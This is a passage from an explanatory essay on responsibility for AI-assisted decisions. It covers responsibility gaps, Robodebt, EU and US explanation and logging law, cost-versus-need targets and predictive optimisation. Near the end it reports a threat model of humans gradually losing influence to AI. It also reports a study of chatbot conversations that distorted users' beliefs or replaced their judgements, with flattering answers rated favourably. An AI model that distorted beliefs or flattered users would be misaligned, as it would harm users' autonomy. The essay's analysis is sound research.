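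Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had left out the indicator that the operators needed. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate how operators can end up with the blame, so her cases can't show how often this happens.

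The doctor in the hospital case is in a similar position. His name is on the patient's chart, and the software may have recorded that he saw the low score and moved on. An investigator would find it much harder to reconstruct why an engineer thought the test data were good enough, or why a manager believed the sales presentation. Philosophers who write about responsibility gaps worry that nobody will be responsible, whereas Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed. Both can happen after the same death, because a hospital that can't identify anyone who meets the usual conditions for responsibility may be tempted to blame the doctor.

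### How responsible overseers feel

Software can also change how responsible people feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather, and had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last flight every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one failure. The analysis covered 274 people.

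Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other groups. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to it. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting everything couldn't save the drone.

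Narrowing the choice improved accuracy only when it left a single option, so the most accurate design was also the one in which people felt least responsible. It is less clear whether they shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't change, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly.

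This was an online experiment. No real drone crashed, and the participants weren't trained overseers. It also measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. People who could only click one button or do nothing may have been right to feel less responsible. A hospital that gives its doctors only a "confirm" button should therefore not expect them to feel responsible for the result, and it would be unfair to treat them as if they had chosen freely.

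### Whether there is a gap at all

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument as a dilemma in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't the kind of thing we can blame, then there is no suitable target for blame. It is a mistake to demand one, so there is still no gap.

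In the hospital case, we would most obviously trace the death to the people who chose to buy the score, set its cut-off and let it influence who got a doctor's attention. Tracing it to them is a good reply to anyone who thinks the model's opacity excuses the hospital. But it makes them responsible for using a score that misses 50 patients a year, which may have been the best choice available. If it was, they did nothing wrong, and we are left with the other half of the dilemma.

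That half is less convincing. The patient in the hospital died after an institution made a choice that benefited most patients and exposed some to a known risk. Even if no individual deserves blame, her family can reasonably expect more than the family of someone killed by lightning, for whom it makes sense to say only that nobody is to blame.

In a 2022 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, Peter Königs argued more cautiously that people who believe in responsibility gaps haven't made clear when they occur, or shown why we should be very concerned if they do. The hospital case supports his first point, since whether it contains a gap depends on how much weight we give to statistical knowledge. His second point is harder to accept if responsibility is what makes hospitals careful. A hospital that could blame the model after every death would have less reason to test it,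 so Königs's optimism seems most justified where something else, such as a duty to pay compensation, still gives hospitals a reason to be careful.

### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps but argues that some of them are good for us. Sometimes a person has two duties and can't fulfil both. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it has to fail one of them, and may feel guilty for years however well she chose. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't really tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it themselves and living with the consequences. Passing the choice to another person only moves the burden, but a machine can make it without suffering.

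The argument fits the choice of which patient gets a ventilator better than it fits our missed patient. The ward doctor thought his patient was safe, so he wasn't choosing between two duties of equal weight, and her family would rightly want to know why he thought so. Even in the ventilator case, someone has to decide how the machine will weigh age against the chance of survival, so part of the burden passes to the people who design or approve it. Danaher claims only that responsibility gaps are sometimes worth having, and warns that some machines make tragic choices harder. An openly announced lottery between the two patients could also spare the doctor the choice, and everyone could see how it worked.

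### Answering without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener starts from the duty to give an answer, whereas much of this dispute assumes that responsibility means blame. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death has nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology.

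In Kiener's view, a person has to answer for a harm if she caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong. She can still escape blame by showing that she took proper care. This differs from strict liability in law, which can make someone pay however careful she was.

On this account, the hospital case has too many responsible people rather than too few. The doctor, the hospital's managers and the developer's engineers all had a duty to guard against missed patients, and all contributed to this death. Kiener doesn't think responsibility is a fixed amount divided among people, so adding more people doesn't relieve anyone of it. Someone who contributed less may have a less pressing duty to answer for the death, but still has that duty.

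David Shoemaker, by contrast, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so the careful lorry driver isn't answerable for the accident. Kiener admits that his own argument isn't conclusive. It rests mainly on how badly we would think of a driver who walked away, but we could think badly of him for lacking sympathy without holding him responsible.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, similarly argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they aren't to blame for harm those systems cause. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the idea to AI agents that act too often for anyone to approve each step. The person in charge sets rules for the agent beforehand and inspects the results afterwards. She has to answer for harm the agent does, even if she isn't at fault,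 because she had the chance to take precautions.

Several people could each truthfully tell the family that they did their best, but perhaps none of them could explain the whole sequence of events or prevent it from happening again. The hospital could put one person in charge of collecting the answers, telling the family what went wrong, and changing how staff use the score. That person might not have caused the death, but would need the authority to make the developer reply and to switch the score off. Whether the family also gets compensation depends on the law.

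### Robodebt, a readable rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that it is possible for no one to be held responsible for harm even when everyone can read the rule that caused it. From 2015, the government used a simple formula to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The government divided each person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, by 26 and assumed that they had earned that amount every fortnight. If this was more than they had declared while on benefits, the government could demand repayment unless they proved the figure wrong.

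Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, so she was entitled to the full amount and owes nothing. But the formula spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year and assumes she earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. At that income she would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so the government claims that it overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$5,850.

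People could find this mistake without looking inside a neural network. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way might not be lawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal or stop the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish such rulings, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't easily learn of them.

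The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to a Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. In July 2023, eight years after the scheme began, a royal commission published its findings on who had known what. Australia's anti-corruption commission declined in 2024 to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

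Matthias's argument can't explain this delay, because officials controlled the scheme, could understand its formula and had legal advice about the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that responsibility gaps can arise with systems that don't learn, and can be gaps in public accountability as well as in blame. People who received Robodebt notices had plenty of evidence that the debts were wrong, but for years they couldn't make anyone with power over the scheme answer for the errors.

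Because the formula was readable, someone with old payslips could still show exactly where her debt came from, and one successful challenge exposed a fault that affected many others. If a trained model had estimated the debts, she would have had no simple sum to check, and officials could have said that nobody could have predicted the errors. But the formula didn't show who had ignored the warnings. The royal commission had to establish that from emails, legal advice and the testimony of ministers and officials.

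## Legal duties to explain, review and record

Australians who received Robodebt notices waited years for a court and a royal commission to get answers from their government. Laws on automated decisions are meant to help people sooner by requiring, for example, a reason for the decision, a review by a person, or a record that someone else can check. These protections depend on where a person lives, and often on how much a human was involved in the decision.

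The lender in the earlier example approves anyone whose risk of default is below 25%. Its model estimated the borrower's risk at 26% because she had missed three payments and owed four months' income, and a loan officer signed the refusal.

### When a score counts as a decision

In the European Union, the main protection for people subject to automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The preamble gives the example of a refused online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it has to let the person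 state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lenders could argue that the word "solely" exempted them, since an officer had signed the refusal. The credit bureau that calculated the score could also reply that it hadn't decided anything. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, took this position in 2018 with a woman who had been refused a loan. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

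The EU's Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The Court of Justice also reasoned that otherwise the woman could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the bureau, which could, would have no duty to do so.

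If our borrower's lender bought her score from a bureau, she can therefore demand an explanation from the bureau. But the Court gave no figure for "strongly", and, as with VioGén, counting how often officers follow the score doesn't show how strongly they rely on it. A regulator could measure this by giving officers the same 100 files twice, once with a poor score attached and once with a good one. If they refused 90 files with the poor score and 10 with the good one, the score would determine the outcome in about 80 cases.

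### What the explanation must contain

The Court addressed what explanations must contain in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Vienna court handling her claim noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her suggested her credit was good, which didn't fit the refusal.

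The Court ruled that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the rule by telling someone how far different data would have changed the result, which resembles the proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell.

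A trained model can meet that standard, since the lender can tell the borrower that one month less of debt would have cut her risk to 23%, which would have been enough. This statement is less reliable if the score varies between runs. Suppose the lender uses a language model whose answers for one applicant have a standard deviation of two percentage points. An applicant who averages 23% would still score 25% or more in 16% of runs, so the lender would be promising too much. Averaging nine runs would reduce that chance to about 0.1%. The lender must also explain the model it actually used, and may be unable to if the vendor has since replaced it.

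A company can no longer refuse to give an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. It has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. The Court held that national law can't impose a blanket ban on access when a trade secret is at stake.

Regulators have fined companies for failing to explain automated decisions. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit score and a high regular income. The bank had answered his questions only with general remarks about scoring. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining automated credit card refusals. Both fines were for inadequate explanations, so they don't show how often such refusals are wrong.

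### Reasons in the United States

In the United States, an applicant who is refused credit has a right to the reasons, whether or not a person took part in the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the result. If it refuses her, it must give its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex models.

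The official commentary lets the lender choose how to find the reasons. It can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can disagree, as these invented figures show:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 14 | 20 |
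| Debt | 15 | 22 | 23 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, she falls furthest behind on debt (7 points, versus 4 on payment history). Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on payment history (10 points, versus 8 on debt). The rule permits either answer. With only two factors, she would probably be told about both. But the commentary advises against giving more than four reasons, so in a model with dozens of factors, the choice of method can determine which ones she is told about. The choice of baseline causes the same problem for Shapley values.

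The law gives her no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal. If the lender used a credit report, she can get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

American courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the developer would not reveal how COMPAS weighed the factors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate the scores.

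The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give reasons for the sentence other than the score. Any report containing the score must warn that the method is secret and that the score describes groups of offenders, not an individual. The US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2017.

Checking the inputs had some value, but Loomis couldn't tell which ones mattered. The judges hadn't seen the formula either, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a European court could at least demand to see the method before deciding how much to disclose.

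### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For a new credit score, the dates are now as follows:

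| Provision | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | The lender takes measures to support its staff's understanding of AI | Already applies |
| Article 12 | The system can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | People can oversee the system and override it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | The lender appoints competent overseers, keeps logs and tells applicants about the system | 2 December 2027 |
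| Article 27 | The lender assesses the effects on fundamental rights before using the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | The lender explains its decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026, with a complication |

For AI in products such as medical devices, the high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards are finished. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the change only provides more time.

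Article 86 would help our borrower even though an officer signed her refusal. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output and entitles her to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The Omnibus did not postpone this article, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a lender can argue that Article 86 covers no credit scores until December 2027. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, published an argument that it may therefore have limited effect beside the GDPR. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, calls for explanations under Article 86 to be good enough for people to challenge a decision.

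The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders' systems have no such deadline. On this wording, a lender that introduces a score in 2027 might never owe its applicants an Article 86 explanation of it. That would depend largely on whether retraining counts as a change of design. A lender could argue that retraining changes only the model's parameters, but a borrower could reply that those parameters determine who gets a loan.

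The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that the Commission extended the comment period to 23 July. The draft covers only which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus requires separate guidelines on logging, oversight and deployers' duties. In November the Commission issued a draft questionnaire for the assessment under Article 27, with comments open until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

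### What a log must hold

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes of these logs: spotting when the system becomes risky or changes substantially, monitoring it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. All three concern the system as a whole, and none is to reconstruct an individual decision, such as refusing someone a loan. The Act lists specific items to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data other high-risk systems must log.

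A lender could therefore keep a log that satisfies the Act and is useless to our borrower. To reconstruct her refusal, a reviewer would need roughly this:

| What the log holds | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| Every input value, its source and its date | Whether the lender recorded a payment wrongly |
| A fingerprint of the model's parameters | Exactly which model scored her |
| The prompt, temperature, random seed and software version | Whether the run can be repeated |
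| Copies of any web pages or documents the system retrieved | What a language model had read |
| The score, the cut-off and any explanation shown | What the officer saw |
| The officer's name, decision, reasons and time spent | Whether a person reviewed the case |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the parameter file. It changes whenever a parameter does, even if the vendor keeps the model's name. Replaying a language model exactly also requires software that adds numbers in a fixed order. Without that software, the log still proves what the score was, which is the most important fact in a dispute about the refusal.

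Even a perfect log of this kind can't show whether an equally accurate model would have approved her. To find out, a reviewer needs the training data and a record of how the lender built and chose the model. The appliedAI Institute recommends giving each dataset and each training run its own identifier, which would let someone trace a model back to its training data.

Logs must also be kept for at least six months, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If the lender refused our borrower on 1 March and deleted its log on 1 September, the log would be gone by the time she complained in October. The SCHUFA case took more than five years from the bureau's first reply to the Court's ruling. Banks may have to keep their logs for longer, because the Act lets them follow the rules on documents in financial services law, according to the text quoted by the software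 company Cyberday. American lenders generally have to keep application records for 25 months. Longer storage also has a drawback for the borrower, since the log holds her financial history, and data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

### Human involvement beyond a signature

Many of these rights depend on whether a person really took part in the decision. In guidelines completed in 2018, Europe's data protection regulators said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the score without influencing the result, the decision still counts as fully automated.

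The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023 in a case against Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff reviewed these cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic because Uber hadn't shown that they had any real influence on the outcome. Uber had to produce the evidence, which matters because a driver can't see what happens inside the company.

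According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires the developer to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but the Act doesn't require a second person to confirm a credit refusal.

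In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty falls on the wrong party. The developer must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the lender controls much of what causes it, such as how many files an officer handles in a day. They also question whether the law should require only awareness rather than address the bias itself. An officer who knows about automation bias may still have no way to tell which scores are wrong.

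Besides warning her, training can teach her when to rely on the AI. Barot describes a 2022 study in which Hussein Mozannar and colleagues showed people selected examples of an AI's right and wrong answers. People trained this way were better at deciding when to leave a question to the AI. A lender could do the same with old loan files, although it would know the outcomes only for people it had lent to.

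Article 14 doesn't set a performance standard for overseers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and reaching better decisions together than either the person or the system would alone. An officer who has an override button but sees only the score might manage the first and fail at the other two. As evidence of oversight, the privacy professionals' association IAPP looks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a stated trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally, and it says an organisation chart isn't enough. Records like these would make it easier to test Ben Green's complaint about oversight that exists only on paper.

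The oversight duty is harder to apply to AI agents. Baum and colleagues point out that the usual models of oversight depend on identifiable moments when a person can intervene, and there may be no such moments while an agent is working. They argue that their approach of setting rules beforehand and inspecting afterwards could satisfy Article 14. Regulators are unlikely to test that interpretation on a credit system before the duty starts in December 2027.

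Human involvement matters even more under British law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. Companies can now automate significant decisions on almost any lawful ground, though stricter conditions remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. These rules don't apply if there was "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging that must consider how far the decision rested on profiling. Ministers can specify what counts as meaningful. Our borrower would therefore keep her right to a review only if her officer's signature was a formality, which she would have trouble proving without the log.

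American states are writing similar tests. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to give people notice, information and in many cases an opt-out when technology replaces human judgement in a significant decision. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Much of a lender's data falls outside these rules because federal financial privacy law already covers it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that provided for reasons and an appeal, but lawmakers postponed it in 2025.

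A New York City law suggests how companies respond to such definitions. Since 2023 the city has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of hiring software, but only if the software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, and some may have decided that their recruiters were involved enough to exempt them, but outsiders could not tell which explanation applied to a given employer.

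## Who sets the goals that forecasts serve

Laws on explanation, review and record-keeping mostly govern how an organisation uses a forecast. They leave the organisation largely free to choose what to forecast and what to do about the result. Before a forecast can lead to an action, someone has to choose an outcome to predict, data to represent it, a probability high enough to justify acting, and a list of possible actions. These choices depend on what people value, so someone has to make them however accurate the forecast is.

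### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a doctor tells two patients that each has a 20% chance that a lump in the thyroid is cancer. They can have an operation now or wait for another scan. Let B be the net benefit of operating if the lump is cancer, and C the net cost of operating if it isn't. Compared with waiting, an operation has an expected value of p × B − (1 − p) × C, where p is the probability of cancer. That is positive when:

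p > C / (C + B)

The first patient has young children and thinks missing a cancer would be nine times as bad as a needless operation. Her threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, so she has the operation. The second patient is a singer whose voice the operation could damage. He thinks missing a cancer would be only three times as bad as a needless operation. His threshold is therefore 25%, so he waits. They agree on the forecast, and both have chosen sensibly by their own values.

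Anyone who sets a cut-off for other people makes this judgement for them. The lender in the earlier examples refuses applicants whose risk of default is 25% or more. If it set that cut-off to maximise profit, a default must cost it three times as much as turning away a good customer. That ratio counts only the lender's money. Suppose a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant as much as it hurts the lender. Counting both harms would double C and raise the cut-off to 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%, so the borrower with a 26% risk would get her loan. Refusals also spare some people a debt they couldn't repay, and counting that benefit would lower the cut-off again.

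The formula compares one action with one alternative, so it can't reveal a better option that nobody has considered. A court that expects a defendant to miss a hearing might think only of jail or bail. In 2020 Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported that a clearer summons form and text-message reminders had cut missed court dates in New York City by 13–21%.

### Predicting cost instead of need

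Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The health systems want to find the patients who need this help most, but medical records have no entry for need, so the developers of one widely used algorithm had it predict each patient's medical costs instead.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied an algorithm's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for a programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

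The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it forecast costs about equally well for both groups. But about $1,801 a year less was spent on care for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include distrust, discrimination, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor. An accurate forecast of spending therefore ranked Black patients below white patients who were just as ill. The researchers calculated that removing the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same forecast would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

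They then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. These are the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Chronic illnesses that flare up | 26.7% | 12.1% |

A developer who judged both models by how well they identified expensive patients would have picked the first. That could be the right choice if the goal was to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call it reasonable because cutting costs was one of the programme's aims. But a health system that says it is looking for the sickest patients needs a different target.

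Human review corrected little of the problem. Doctors considered patients whose scores were above the 55th percentile for the programme, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. Doctors could assess their own patients but could hardly have noticed a pattern across thousands of others.

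The manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health. Chicago Booth puts the reduction in bias at 86%, and the health-care foundation NIHCM at 84%. Even a perfect measure of illness wouldn't be enough to decide who should get extra appointments, because the sickest patients aren't always the ones whom those appointments help most.

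### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that such problems are typical. By predictive optimisation they mean using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They found 47 examples and studied eight closely, including these:

| System | What people care about | What the system predicts | Decision |
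|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk if released before trial | Rearrest within two years or a missed court date | Release or bail |
| Allegheny County's tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or several referrals within two years | Whether to investigate |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of college | For example, enrolment until the next autumn | Whether to offer help |

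One of their seven objections is that a good prediction may not identify a good action. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is failing her courses and the other because she is moving to another city. Tutoring might keep the first enrolled but not the second, and the forecast alone doesn't distinguish them.

Another objection concerns fairness between groups. Suppose 60% of the people a court's score labels high risk would be rearrested, and 20% of those it labels low risk, whichever group they belong to:

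| 100 people in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 75 | 25 |
| Labelled low risk | 25 | 75 |
| Would not be rearrested | 50 | 70 |
| Labelled high risk among those 50 or 70 | 30 (60%) | 10 (14%) |

The labels are calibrated in both groups, but harmless people in group A are about four times as likely to get the high-risk label as those in the other group. When groups have different rates of rearrest, an imperfect score generally can't be calibrated and also make each kind of error equally common in both groups. The court has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

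People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donated kidneys partly by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting a transplant, which would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such systems before anyone uses them. At present, critics usually have to show that a system does harm.

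Defenders can reply that people who decide without a forecast have goals too, and often don't state them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement can be biased and inconsistent, and that agencies often write rules with vague aims and never test them. In the bail study described earlier, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. An explicit target also gives outsiders something to criticise. The researchers could trace the hospital's problem to one variable, whereas a doctor who tended to favour the most insistent patients might have left no record of doing so.

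This is a good argument against returning to unaided judgement, but it is still fair to ask developers to justify their system. They could do this by comparing it with whatever it would replace. The comparison should include simple formulas, since Wang and colleagues cite evidence that some formulas people can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) describes later work in which researchers also urge designers to focus on the effects of using a system rather than on prediction alone.

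### How sensible delegation could weaken human influence

A hospital can replace a bad target if someone with authority notices the problem. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry that a whole society could lose this ability, even if no AI tries to seize power. Each organisation might have a good reason to hand decisions to AI, but together these choices could leave people with little influence over the economy, culture and government.

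People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions need their work. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. It would have less reason if most of its money came from taxing AI companies. Labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so nobody has seen how a modern state behaves without this dependence.

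Competition could bring about the change even if many people resisted it. Suppose firms that let AI make their investment decisions start with 10% of an economy and grow by 10% a year, while firms whose managers review each decision grow by 4%. Even if no manager changed her mind, the first group would have just over half the economy after 40 years and about 91% after 80. Kulveit and colleagues add that the winners could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the trend harder to reverse.

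The argument holds only if human review remains a disadvantage. In tasks where people improve on the AI's decisions, firms that kept human reviewers could grow faster. That advantage may shrink as AI improves and people get less practice.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that people would keep control if AI reliably served their interests. If wages disappeared, capital owners would still receive income, and their AIs could invest it for them. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people, rather than everyone losing it. He also thinks that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good for people, and that they would have time to respond to a gradual problem.

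His first point would be little comfort to people who own no capital. It also assumes that governments would keep protecting the owners' property, while Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive to people. His point about trustworthy AI is stronger. The singer with the thyroid lump loses nothing important if an AI reads his scan, as long as he still decides how much risk to his voice he will accept.

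Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include forces that worsen the problem but omit those that would slow it down, such as organised resistance. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. Robodebt offers some support to both sides. People resisted, and the government conceded that its method was unlawful, but only four years after the scheme began.

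### Personal judgements

Researchers have begun to measure how individuals delegate judgements to language models. If a model gives a couple a 70% chance of breaking up, the person who asked still has to decide what to do. An answer like "leave him" combines the forecast with a judgement about how likely a breakup must be to justify leaving.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem was distorted beliefs, which could have occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of at least one of the three problems could have occurred in about 8% of conversations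 about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the model's messages word for word.

These rates measure potential harm. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following advice don't necessarily return to say so. The study covers one week of conversations with one company's chatbot, and some of the researchers work for that company. In separate feedback data, users rated potentially harmful conversations more favorably than average, so a company that trained its models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

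In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) distinguished asking a model for a verdict ("What should my fitness goals be?") from asking for help in reaching one. They used an AI model to classify 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The share that asked for a verdict rose over the period. Only 12 of the 52 had correctly identified how they most often used AI for personal questions. After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to.

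A 520-person experiment suggests that people ask an AI for a verdict more often than they ask another person. All participants talked to an AI about a decision they faced, but some believed it was another participant. Participants asked for a verdict in 20.0% of messages when they knew it was an AI and 11.1% when they thought it was a person. The AI may have written differently when it played a human, which could explain part of the gap.

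How often people ask a chatbot for verdicts also depends on how it behaves. In data from a three-week study of 1,015 people, participants asked for verdicts in 5.4% of messages to a chatbot that flattered them and 5.5% of messages to one that kept challenging them, compared with 4.4% for a balanced one.

The 52 donors were regular users who volunteered their data, so their histories may not be typical. People can also ask for a verdict without obeying it. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin toss reflected what they already preferred. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer may similarly learn what she wants.

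### Who gets the best forecasts

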